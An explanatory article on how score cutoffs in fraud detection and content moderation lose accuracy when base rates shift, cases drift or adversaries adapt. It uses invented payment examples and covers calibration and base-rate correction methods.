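# How Cutoffs for Automatic Decisions Decay When Cases Change and Adversaries Adapt

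## How scores divide cases between automatic decisions and human review

Payment companies, email providers and social media platforms have to decide whether to let through each card payment, message or post, and they receive far more of these cases than people could review. Most operators first use a statistical model, trained on past cases, to give each new case a score. The score is treated here as the estimated probability that the case is bad, meaning fraud, spam or a violation of the platform's rules. The operator decides the clear cases automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

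Short deadlines and large caseloads both lead operators to automate decisions. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, by Mao, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft (2018), reports that an online shop typically has between 20 milliseconds and one second to accept or refuse a purchase, while a human reviewer needs minutes or hours. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites company figures from 2023 showing that Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which works out to about four million posts per reviewer each month.

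### Two cutoffs, three bands

A cutoff is a score at which the handling of a case changes. The systems described here have two. The system automatically approves every case that scores below the lower cutoff and blocks every case that scores above the upper one. These two ranges of scores are the automatic bands. People review the cases that score between the cutoffs, a range called the review band. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) calls this a double-threshold policy and applies it to fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation.

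The model and the cutoffs are separate. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a different system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. An operator can therefore move a cutoff without changing the model. Engineers can also replace the model and keep the old cutoffs, but this is risky because a score of 0.80 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.80 from the old one.

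Stripe, which processes online payments, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, scores from 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and scores of 75 or more as high risk. In the examples in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe approves a payment scored 23, sends one scored 68 to manual review, and blocks one scored 92. Only some plans include the review queue. Without it, elevated-risk payments go through by default, including the fraudulent ones.

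Meta gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health. If someone reposts it as a screenshot with a computer's menu bar along the top, the match is close enough for software to remove the copy. A third image looks almost the same, but two changed words make its headline true. A person can easily see the difference, but a model often fails to detect it, so this is a natural case for human review. Meta sends reviewers posts whose sentiment is unclear or whose meaning depends on context, and ranks them by severity and speed of spread as well as by the likelihood of a violation (Meta, 2024).

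Lykouris and Weng object that fixed cutoffs don't adjust to how many posts arrive or how many reviewers are on shift. Posts wait for review on busy days, while on quiet days reviewers have time to check some of the posts that are decided automatically.

### One million payments

These numbers are invented for illustration. A payment company handles 1,000,000 payments a week, of which 1% are fraud. It approves payments scored under 0.02, blocks those scored over 0.80 and reviews the rest. It blocks 60% of the fraudulent payments, reviews 20% and approves 20%. It blocks 0.1% of the legitimate payments, reviews 2.9% and approves 97%.

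| Band | Frauds | Legitimate | Total | Share that is fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked (over 0.80) | 6,000 | 990 | 6,990 | 85.8% |
| Reviewed (0.02 to 0.80) | 2,000 | 28,710 | 30,710 | 6.5% |
| Approved (under 0.02) | 2,000 | 960,300 | 962,300 | 0.21% |
| All payments | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The base rate is the share of incoming cases that are bad, here 1%. Precision is the share of blocked or flagged cases that are bad. Of the 6,990 blocked payments, 6,000 are bad, so the precision of automatic blocking is 85.8%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the system blocks or flags. It is 60% for automatic blocking alone and 80% if cases sent to reviewers count as flagged.

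An error rate depends on the total it is measured against. The 990 wrongly blocked payments are 0.1% of legitimate payments but 14.2% of all blocked payments. The second figure depends heavily on the base rate of fraud, because the total includes correctly blocked frauds.

Base rates are also low on real platforms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky were unsafe, compared with 83.7% of the posts on which Bluesky's moderation service had acted. Two of the researchers labeled the posts by hand. The second figure is in effect the service's precision. Meta publishes a similar number, defined in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) as the percentage of removals that were correct. By mid-2026 it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards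 Enforcement Report* (2026). This number covers every kind of removal, so it does not give the precision of automatic removals alone.

Raising the upper cutoff usually increases precision but lowers recall, because the system then blocks only the cases it scores highest. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the cutoffs of its automated systems, and by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta also switched off some error-prone systems in the same months, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the higher cutoffs.

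### Calibration and the reliability table

The meaning of a cutoff of 0.80 depends on how well the scores match outcomes. Scores are calibrated when they match, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out bad. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X) = α] = α, where f(X) is the score of a case with features X, and Y is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one. The average of Y among cases with score α is the share of those cases that are bad, and the equation requires this share to equal α.

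Calibrated scores let an operator predict errors before outcomes are known. Muric and Minton work out that a blocked payment with score p adds 1 − p to the expected number of wrongful blocks, and an approved payment with score p adds p to the expected number of missed frauds. If the 6,990 blocked payments have an average score of 0.858, the operator should expect about 990 wrongful blocks. Blocked payments scored just over the 0.80 cutoff are the most likely to be legitimate, with about a one in five chance, while the average chance across all blocked payments is lower.

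Calibration can't be checked on a single case, so analysts usually use a reliability table, which sorts cases into bins by score and compares each bin's scores with what happened. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reprints a 1920 table by Hallenbeck that groups 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have given about 7 rainy days, and one extra is well within chance, so a bin needs many cases before it can show that scores are miscalibrated. The analyst must also decide where to draw the bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) plots one season of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and proposes a method that sets the bins from the data instead.

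A reliability table for the invented week of payments could look like this:

| Score range | Payments | Average score | Frauds | Observed fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | 962,300 | 0.002 | 2,000 | 0.21% |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 27,000 | 0.04 | 1,080 | 4.0% |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 3,000 | 0.18 | 540 | 18.0% |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 710 | 0.54 | 380 | 53.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 5,190 | 0.83 | 4,308 | 83.0% |
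| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1,800 | 0.94 | 1,692 | 94.0% |

The average score and the observed fraud rate agree in every row, so these scores are calibrated. If only 60% of the payments between 0.80 and 0.90 had been fraud, the scores in that range would be too high, and the company would be rejecting about 1,200 more legitimate payments a week than it expected. The company can fill in the last two columns only slowly, because cardholders' disputes can take weeks or months to reach the merchant.

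Models are not automatically calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six openly available language models, all small by 2026 standards, to judge about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. All six were overconfident. Calibration is also not enough on its own. Of the five models Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error but also missed the largest share of harmful content, 54%. Fisch and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns the base rate to everything. In the payment example, it would score every payment 0.01 and be perfectly calibrated, but the company would approve all 10,000 frauds.

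### Four ways the cases can change

Operators choose cutoffs on past cases, and the cases then change. Statisticians sort the changes by what stays the same.

Label shift is a change in the base rate of bad cases while bad cases and good cases each look the same as before. In flu season, a larger share of a clinic's coughing patients have flu, though flu and colds cause the same symptoms as in summer. In payments, Mao and colleagues write, label shift happens when fraudsters find a loophole and place many more orders.

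Covariate shift occurs when the mix of incoming cases changes but the chance that a case with given features is bad stays the same. For example, a clinic in a university town sees older patients on average when students leave for the summer, but a 70-year-old with a cough is as likely to have pneumonia as during term.

Concept drift is a change in the chance that a case with given features is bad. In *Bandits for Online Calibration*, Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022) give an example from their work on Meta's moderation system. After the European football championship final in 2021, people used certain emojis, harmless in other settings, as racist abuse of Black players. Meta quickly added a special model for posts that combined these emojis with talk of football.

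Adversarial drift is a change caused by people who alter their behavior to get past the system, as when drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate after it. The name refers to the cause, so adversarial drift can take any of the statistical forms above. Unlike other drift, it is aimed at the system's weak points.

The categories overlap. When flu becomes more common, a cough is more likely to be flu, so label shift also changes the quantity that defines concept drift. People usually reserve the term "concept drift" for cases where the meaning of the features has changed. Covariate shift is easy to misdiagnose. Mao and colleagues mention customers who switch from one product to another after an advertising campaign. If a smaller proportion of fraudsters switch, purchases of the advertised product become safer, and the old scores for them are too high.

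Real figures are rarely enough to tell which kind of change has occurred. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, an increase of about a third that Meta attributes to real-world events. This was label shift if the new footage resembled the old, but if it came from a new war and looked different, then the appearance of violent content had changed as well as its prevalence.

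### A cutoff as a promise

With cutoffs at 0.02 and 0.80, the payment company expects about 14% of its blocks to be mistaken and about 0.2% of the payments it approves to be fraud. These estimates come from past payments, so they apply only to payments drawn from the same population. Even covariate shift, in which the mix of payments changes but the chance of fraud for each kind does not, can make them wrong. Scores that match the true chance of fraud for every kind of payment stay accurate in a new mix, although the number of cases in each band will change. If scores are too high for one kind and too low for another, the errors may cancel out in the old mix but not in the new one.

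Some new populations harm a model's performance much more than others. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected ten datasets in which the test cases differ from the training cases, such as tissue slides from a different hospital. One model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% of the time in Africa. But they chose datasets where performance fell and left out others where the population changed without appreciable harm. A change in the cases is therefore a reason to check a cutoff, but it doesn't prove that the cutoff has failed.

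Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that past data alone cannot guarantee the current error rate. A company doesn't yet know the outcomes of the payments it is approving today. They could all be legitimate or all be fraudulent, and its records up to now would be the same either way. The company would make the same decisions in both cases, but its error rate on these payments would be zero in the first and 100% in the second. Any guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on how fast things change.

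Deng makes the limit explicit by adding an allowance that grows with the age of the evidence:

current error rate ≤ past error rate + (assumed change per week × age in weeks)

Suppose the company measured its 0.21% fraud rate among approved payments eight weeks ago and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a week. Ignoring sampling error, it can promise a rate of at most 0.37% today. If the rate can in fact rise by 0.05 points a week, the true rate may be as high as 0.61%. The company has to choose the assumed maximum weekly rise in advance, using its own judgment, because changes in the scores do not show how fast the fraud rate can rise.

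## Working out what a base-rate change does to a fixed cutoff

A company doesn't always have to assume worst-case drift, because some kinds of change have predictable effects. The effects of label shift are the easiest to calculate, because only the base rate changes, while frauds and legitimate payments each keep the same distribution of scores. The company can then work out the errors in every band from the old error rates and the new base rate.

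### Precision at a new base rate

The precision of automatic blocking depends on the base rate π, the recall R and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of legitimate payments that the system blocks. Out of all payments, the system correctly blocks a share πR and wrongly blocks a share (1 − π)F. Precision is the correct blocks divided by all blocks:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The invented payment company's model has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at its cutoff. If fraud falls from 1% to 0.3% of payments, correct blocks fall from 0.6% to 0.18% of all payments, while wrongful blocks stay at about 0.1%. Precision drops from 85.8% to 64.4%, even though the model and the cutoff haven't changed.

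| Per million payments | Fraud at 0.3% | Fraud at 1% | Fraud at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 1,800 | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 997 | 990 | 970 |
| Precision of blocking | 64.4% | 85.8% | 94.9% |
| Frauds approved | 600 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Legitimate payments approved | 967,090 | 960,300 | 940,900 |
| Fraud among approved payments | 0.06% | 0.21% | 0.63% |

When fraud becomes rarer, the error rate in the blocked band rises, because the number of legitimate payments blocked hardly changes while the number of correct blocks falls by 70%. When fraud becomes more common, the error rate in the approved band rises. If fraud triples, the number of frauds approved also triples, while the total number of approvals stays almost the same.

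The company may not notice the fall in precision, because it blocks about as many honest customers as before and complaints stay level. But for each honest customer it blocks, it now stops 1.8 frauds instead of six. The review queue is also a weak signal of changes in the fraud rate. When fraud triples from 1% to 3%, the queue grows by only 11%, because most of the payments in it are legitimate.

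The formula is old, but people rarely check it on real data because an operator usually can't tell which detections are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, could check it by comparing a rule's detections of economic announcements with the official release dates. The rule detects announcements from sudden moves in the price of a stock-index future. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of dates, 100% and 82% of which had announcements. On a third set, where only 10.5% of the dates had one, precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% the formula predicted.

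The first two tests gave almost no warning because they contained few dates without an announcement. Only those dates could produce false alarms, so there were few of them even though the rule's false-alarm rate was about 36%. A moderation team has the same problem if it tests a model mainly on posts that users have reported.

### Why recall and AUC do not show the problem

Recall is 60% in every column of the table. It is calculated only from frauds, so the number of legitimate payments doesn't affect it. The false-alarm rate is calculated only from legitimate payments, so it doesn't change either.

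Analysts often summarize a model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Because the comparison always takes one case from each group, AUC doesn't depend on how common each group is. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which AUC is 0.934 both when half the cases are positive and when 5% are, but precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2%.

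Average precision, which summarizes precision over all cutoffs, changes with the base rate. In *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), it differed between base rates of 50% and 1%, while AUC stayed the same. A random ranking has an average precision close to the base rate, so average precision can drop because bad cases became rarer, even if the model ranks them as well as before. An operator who also tracks AUC can more easily distinguish such a drop from one caused by worse ranking.

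### The preferred model can change with prevalence

Content moderators usually call the base rate prevalence. Hu compared moderation models by a cost that depends on it:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. With λ, the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss, set to 1, Hu found that Qwen had the lowest total error in most conditions, but that OLMo was preferable when at most 5% of content was harmful. However, the published error rates imply that OLMo has a lower total error than Qwen whenever less than about 16% of content is harmful.

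OLMo's advantage at low prevalence is less useful than it sounds, because wherever OLMo beats Qwen under equal weights (λ = 1), flagging nothing has an even lower cost. At those weights, a system that flags nothing has a cost of π, which is lower than OLMo's whenever less than about 17.6% of content is harmful. Few platforms would weight misses and false alarms equally. If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, and 2.7% of posts are harmful, as in the random sample from Bluesky, the cost is 0.20 for Qwen, 0.24 for OLMo and 0.27 for flagging nothing.

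Prevalence also changes how often the same model's flags are correct. About 83% of Qwen's flags are correct on a test set like Hu's, where half the examples are harmful. If its error rates stayed the same on a stream where 2.7% of posts are harmful, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

The correction is simplest in odds. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a score of 0.80 has odds of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a payment is fraud equal the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence, which is how much more often frauds have these features than legitimate payments do. Label shift leaves that factor alone, so only the base-rate odds need replacing:

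new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same rule for any number of classes. When fraud falls from 1% to 0.3%, the base-rate odds fall from 0.0101 to 0.0030, a ratio of 0.298. The odds for a score of 0.80 fall from 4 to 1.19, a fraud probability of about 0.54, so a payment just over the cutoff is now almost as likely to be legitimate as fraudulent.

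To block only payments with at least an 80% chance of fraud, the company needs old odds of 4 / 0.298, or 13.4, which is a score of about 0.93. It can raise the cutoff to 0.93, or correct every score and keep the cutoff at 0.80. Both choices block the same payments, because the correction doesn't change their order.

The lower cutoff also needs correcting when fraud rises. At a base rate of 3%, a score of 0.02 means a probability of about 0.06, so the company would have to lower this cutoff to about 0.007 for it to still mean a probability of 0.02. Smaller changes in the base rate matter less. Meta reported a rise of about a third in violent content. If that rise was label shift, a score of 0.80 for such content came to mean a probability of about 0.84.

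With a cutoff of 0.93, the company would automatically block less than 17% of frauds instead of 60%, because 4,308 of the 6,000 frauds it blocks in an ordinary week score between 0.80 and 0.90. At the lower base rate, it would also send at least 2,180 more payments a week to reviewers. Raising the cutoff is still the right choice if the company picked 0.80 by weighing the harm of a wrongful block against the loss from a fraud. If it has promised to stop 60% of frauds automatically, it should keep the cutoff at 0.80 and accept the lower precision.

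The old base rate in the formula must be the one the scores reflect. Teams often add fraud cases to the training data because real ones are scarce. If the scores still reflect a training set that was half fraud, the old base-rate odds are 1. An analyst who instead used the 1% rate from live payments would get corrected odds 99 times too high.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

The company can estimate this week's fraud rate before disputes arrive by averaging the week's scores, but the estimate is wrong when the fraud rate changes, because every score has the old base rate built into it. In an ordinary week the average is 1%, which is correct. In a week with 0.3% fraud, it is about 0.62%.

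Saerens and colleagues solve this with a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the labels. The analyst starts with the old base rate as a guess and corrects every score to fit it. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess, and the analyst repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. For the six score ranges in the company's reliability table, in a week with 0.3% fraud, the first four new guesses are 0.62%, 0.46%, 0.39% and 0.35%, and the guess settles at 0.30%.

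Real scores give less exact results. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data that was half one class, then tested it on sets where that class made up 10%. EM estimated the share at 14.7% on average. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true share. When the base rate had not changed, the correction slightly lowered accuracy, from 87.0% to 86.9%, so Saerens and colleagues advise testing for a change before correcting. With a million payments a week, however, even a trivial change will be statistically significant, so the operator also has to judge whether it is big enough to matter.

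Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, work from decisions instead of probabilities. They call their method black box shift estimation. It needs the model's error rates on labeled past cases and a count of its decisions on new ones. With two classes, if q is the new base rate, the share of payments that the system blocks is

b = qR + (1 − q)F

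and solving for q gives

q = (b − F) / (R − F)

In the week with less fraud, the company blocks 2,797 of its million payments, or 0.2797%. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.1797%, and dividing by 0.599 gives a fraud rate of 0.30%.

The method works with badly calibrated scores, since it uses only the decisions. It fails if the system blocks frauds and legitimate payments at the same rate, because R − F is then zero. Lipton and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the samples grow, but their error bound is looser when one class is rare in the labeled data. Suppose the company had measured its false-alarm rate on only 100,000 legitimate payments. It would expect about 100 false alarms, and chance could easily make the count 80 or 120. The estimated fraud rate could then range from 0.27% to 0.33%.

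Lipton and colleagues trace the basic calculation to epidemiology in 1966. Saerens and colleagues used a version of it as the baseline for EM. On the test with a true share of 10%, that version estimated 18.1%.

### What newer methods add

Recent work has mostly tried to reduce or measure the error of these estimates. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) presents a two-class method that gives both a single estimate of the base rate and a range. The method sorts scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labeled cases, learns how bad and good cases spread across the bins, and finds which mixtures of the two could have produced the new scores. In simulations, its 90% intervals were narrower than those of eleven other methods when the model's AUC was at least 0.86, and they still contained the true rate often enough. EM had the second-narrowest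 intervals, and its single estimates were slightly more accurate than the new method's on several real datasets.

EM relies heavily on calibration. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, tested estimators on a ten-class image dataset called CIFAR-10. Under severe label shift, with 4,000 labeled images for calibration, EM's error was 10.4 on uncalibrated scores and 1.03 on scores calibrated by the best method. A refined version of black box shift estimation barely changed, from 2.60 to 2.81. Their own method, LEIP, starts from the classes of the most confident predictions and then corrects the remaining cases one at a time. Its error on the calibrated scores was 0.96. (These are squared errors in the ratio of new to old class shares, in thousandths.)

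Better estimates did not reliably lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that correcting the scores under severe shift raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average recall across classes, because the model missed more cases from rare classes. The payment company faces the same trade-off when it moves its cutoff to 0.93.

*Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) reduces the error for rare classes by borrowing information from similar ones. On CIFAR-10, the summed error in the class shares fell from 0.112 with ordinary black box shift estimation to 0.025 with this method. EM did worst in this comparison, at 0.194. Differences in calibration might explain why the two studies disagree about EM. Borrowing could help a platform that sorts posts into dozens of violation types, but a fraud model with two classes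 has no similar classes to borrow from.

Evidence from rare classes is generally limited. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most estimators on fairly small datasets and have seldom accounted for imbalanced training data. Fraud datasets are large and very imbalanced.

### Testing whether bad cases still look the same

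All these estimates depend on bad cases and good cases each still getting the scores they used to get. If the company faces covariate shift instead, EM is the wrong tool. In the week when the average score was 0.62%, customers might have made fewer of the risky kinds of purchase, with each kind as risky as before. The true fraud rate would then be 0.62%, and the scores would need no correction. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tested this situation and found that averaging the scores beat EM and the other standard estimators.

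A change of tactics causes worse errors. Suppose fraud stays at 1%, but fraudsters learn to avoid the features the model relies on, and the share of frauds it blocks falls from 60% to 20%. The company now blocks 0.299% of payments, and black box shift estimation gives a fraud rate of 0.33%. The company wrongly concludes that fraud has fallen by two-thirds and raises its upper cutoff to about 0.92, so it blocks even less of the fraud.

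The company can catch some of these errors by estimating the base rate separately from each band. If the evading frauds in this example land in the review band, the share of payments going to review rises from 3.07% to 3.47%. In an ordinary week reviewers receive 20% of frauds and 2.9% of legitimate payments, so the same calculation on the review band gives a fraud rate of 3.3%, ten times the estimate from the blocked band. No single base rate fits both bands, so the assumption must be false. A system that records only whether it blocked each payment can't run this check, because it has no second estimate to compare with the first.

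Agreement between the bands is much weaker evidence. In the next example, the fraud rate doubles to 2%, and a new tactic halves the share of frauds that land in each of the upper two bands.

| | Ordinary week | Week of the new tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Payments blocked | 6,990 | 6,980 |
| Payments reviewed | 30,710 | 30,420 |
| Payments approved | 962,300 | 962,600 |
| Frauds approved | 2,000 | 12,000 |

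The company is approving six times as many frauds, but scores alone can't reveal the increase because the additional frauds score like legitimate payments. Every band stays within 1% of its usual size, and the estimated fraud rate is 1.0% from the blocked band and 0.8% from the review band, so the company would probably conclude that nothing had happened.

Some researchers have loosened the assumption. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of subclasses whose proportions can change. In fraud, the subclasses could be tactics such as testing stolen card numbers and taking over accounts. This handles a new mix of known tactics, but not a tactic missing from the training data, because it has no subclass. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the base rate change by a different amount in each segment, for example when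 fraud rises only in gift-card purchases. It still assumes that bad cases within each segment look the same as before.

Testing the assumption directly takes a small number of recent labels. If it holds, about 120 of 200 recently confirmed frauds should have scored over 0.80, and chance would rarely move that count outside 106 to 134. In the week of the new tactic, the count would be about 60. The 200 frauds have to represent all three bands, including the approved payments, which nobody has reviewed.

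## Measuring how far confidence has drifted from accuracy

When confirmed frauds no longer score the way frauds used to, correcting for a new base rate isn't enough, and the company has to measure how wrong its scores have become. Researchers usually do this by comparing a model's accuracy with its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its decision being correct. For a payment scored p, confidence is p if the system blocks the payment and 1 − p if it approves it. If the system approves a fraud scored 0.01, for example, it is wrong with 99% confidence. Such confident errors fall in the automatic bands, where no reviewer sees them.

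### How a model becomes confidently wrong

Covariate shift causes confident errors when it brings in cases that were rare in the training data. Suppose the company has handled few orders above $500, and the risk of fraud rises with the amount up to $500. The model extends this trend to larger orders because it had too few examples of them to learn otherwise. When business customers start placing $5,000 orders, many of these score over 0.90, even though orders like these have always been mostly legitimate.

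Concept drift can cause confident errors on cases that look familiar. Suppose criminals gain control of many accounts that honest customers opened years ago. In the training data, an old account was strong evidence of honesty, so the model still gives payments from these accounts scores near 0.01. A check for unusual payments could catch the $5,000 orders but would probably miss these payments.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found errors of this kind among Android apps that looked familiar. One method they tested, CADE, treats an app as doubtful if it lies far from the typical harmless or malicious app. But its errors clustered among apps at ordinary distances, where confidence was high.

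### Wrong values and wrong order

In a value failure, the scores are too high or too low, but riskier payments still get higher scores. In an order failure, a higher score no longer means a higher risk. The two can look alike until the company compares scores with outcomes.

Take the 7,700 payments that score over 0.40 in an ordinary week. In the earlier reliability table, the fraud rates in the three score ranges were 53.5%, 83.0% and 94.0%. After a value failure, the table might look like this:

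| Score range | Payments | Average score | Frauds | Observed fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 710 | 0.54 | 178 | 25% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 5,190 | 0.83 | 3,114 | 60% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1,800 | 0.94 | 1,530 | 85% |

The company can correct this by refitting the map from scores to probabilities, so that a score of 0.83 becomes a probability of 0.60 and 0.94 becomes 0.85. If it still wants to block only payments with at least an 80% chance of fraud, it will block roughly the 1,800 payments in the top range. That is far fewer than before, but 85% of them are fraud.

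After an order failure, the same payments could contain the same number of frauds, spread evenly:

| Score range | Payments | Average score | Frauds | Observed fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 710 | 0.54 | 445 | 63% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 5,190 | 0.83 | 3,250 | 63% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1,800 | 0.94 | 1,127 | 63% |

Refitting now turns every score in the table into 0.63. The new scores are accurate, but no cutoff can pick out a group that is 80% fraud. Until the company has a model that uses other information, it has to either send all 7,700 payments to reviewers or accept many more wrongful blocks.

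Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, explain why recalibration has this limit. Most methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so a system that decides the most confident 90% of cases decides the same cases before and after. In their tests on images from 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, made confidence more accurate but hardly improved the ranking of right and wrong decisions. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, improved the ranking most. A more flexible refit could swap whole score ranges, for example if payments scored 0.95 had become safer than those scored 0.85, but it can't separate two payments with the same score.

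Researchers have long documented models whose score values are inaccurate. Davis and colleagues (2017) found that models predicting kidney injury in hospital patients continued to rank patients well over time but increasingly overestimated their risk. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) found that the raw scores of two abuse classifiers matched human judgments poorly on tweets directed at candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They recalibrated the scores with newly labeled tweets.

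### What the usual measures miss near a cutoff

The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. The analyst takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin of a reliability table and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of cases in bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The same formula applies to fraud scores, using the average score and the observed fraud rate. It gives 0.092 × 0.29 + 0.674 × 0.23 + 0.234 × 0.09, or about 0.20, for the value-failure table and 0.22 for the order-failure table. The results are close, even though refitting can repair only one of the two failures.

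The result also depends heavily on which cases the analyst includes. Payments scored over 0.40 make up only 0.77% of the week's million payments. If all the lower scores are still accurate, the value failure produces a calibration error of about 0.0016 over all payments, which looks excellent even though the share of blocked payments that are fraud has fallen from 86% to 66%. Wide bins can also hide errors. A bin from 0.75 to 0.85 mixes reviewed payments with blocked ones, so scores that are too low on one side of the cutoff can cancel scores that are too high on the other.

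The accuracy-coverage curve shows whether the system is more accurate on the cases it is more confident about. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. The analyst ranks the cases from most to least confident and plots the accuracy on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, up to all of them. Many papers plot the error rate instead and call the result a risk-coverage curve.

Rabanser and Papernot compare this curve with the best possible curve for a model of the same overall accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of cases, a perfect ranking would put every correct decision first. Accuracy would be 100% up to 80% coverage and then decline, reaching 89% (0.80 / 0.90) at 90% coverage. The distance between the real curve and this bound measures how much accuracy the system loses by choosing the wrong cases to decide.

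The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so it stays the same however inflated the scores are. It shows the accuracy the company could get at each coverage by choosing a new cutoff, but not how the current cutoff of 0.80 performs.

A single curve for all decisions also hides changes in the smaller automatic band, the blocks. In an ordinary week the company decides 96.9% of payments automatically, and 99.69% of those decisions are right, compared with 99.55% after the value failure. The drop looks trivial because approvals outnumber blocks by more than 130 to 1.

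The company should therefore separately measure the share of blocked payments that are legitimate and the share of approved payments that are fraud. In this example, wrongful blocks rise from 990 to 2,346 a week while the error rate among approvals stays the same, so the blocking cutoff needs attention. The company should also check the payments just above that cutoff, only 60% of which are now fraud.

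### Confidence under simulated and real shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but often fails when the data shifts even moderately. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues saw the same failure in models that classify satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained image models and tested them on four datasets with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity.

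With medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. Among models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling did not reduce calibration error on these cloudy images, because the researchers had fitted it on clear ones. The error averaged 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Choosing the model with the best calibration on clear images also helped little, since the calibration rankings on clear and cloudy images had a correlation of only 0.07.

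Lehmann and colleagues also counted a particularly dangerous type of error, in which the simulated damage moved an image by more than the median distance in the model's internal representation and the model then got it wrong with confidence above 0.9. These errors made up 9.9% of test samples on average, about 14% for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for models pretrained on ordinary photographs. A system that deferred only cases with confidence below 0.9 would have decided all of them automatically. Deferring the least confident 10% of images improved accuracy less and less as the damage grew, until it made no improvement.

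The 9.9% figure comes from simulated damage and a single training run, so it is not an estimate for fraud or moderation. It also leaves out confident errors on the less displaced half of the images.

Rabanser and Papernot found a similar trend on photographs with simulated corruption and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the corruption worsened, the accuracy-coverage curve fell further below its upper bound.

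Malware resembles fraud more closely, because some of the change comes from people trying to escape detection. Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on about 68,000 Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from 30 later months, through December 2024. Each month the detectors learned from up to 400 newly labeled apps. A separate rule withheld the apps with the most uncertain predictions, with a target of 400 a month on average in the main test.

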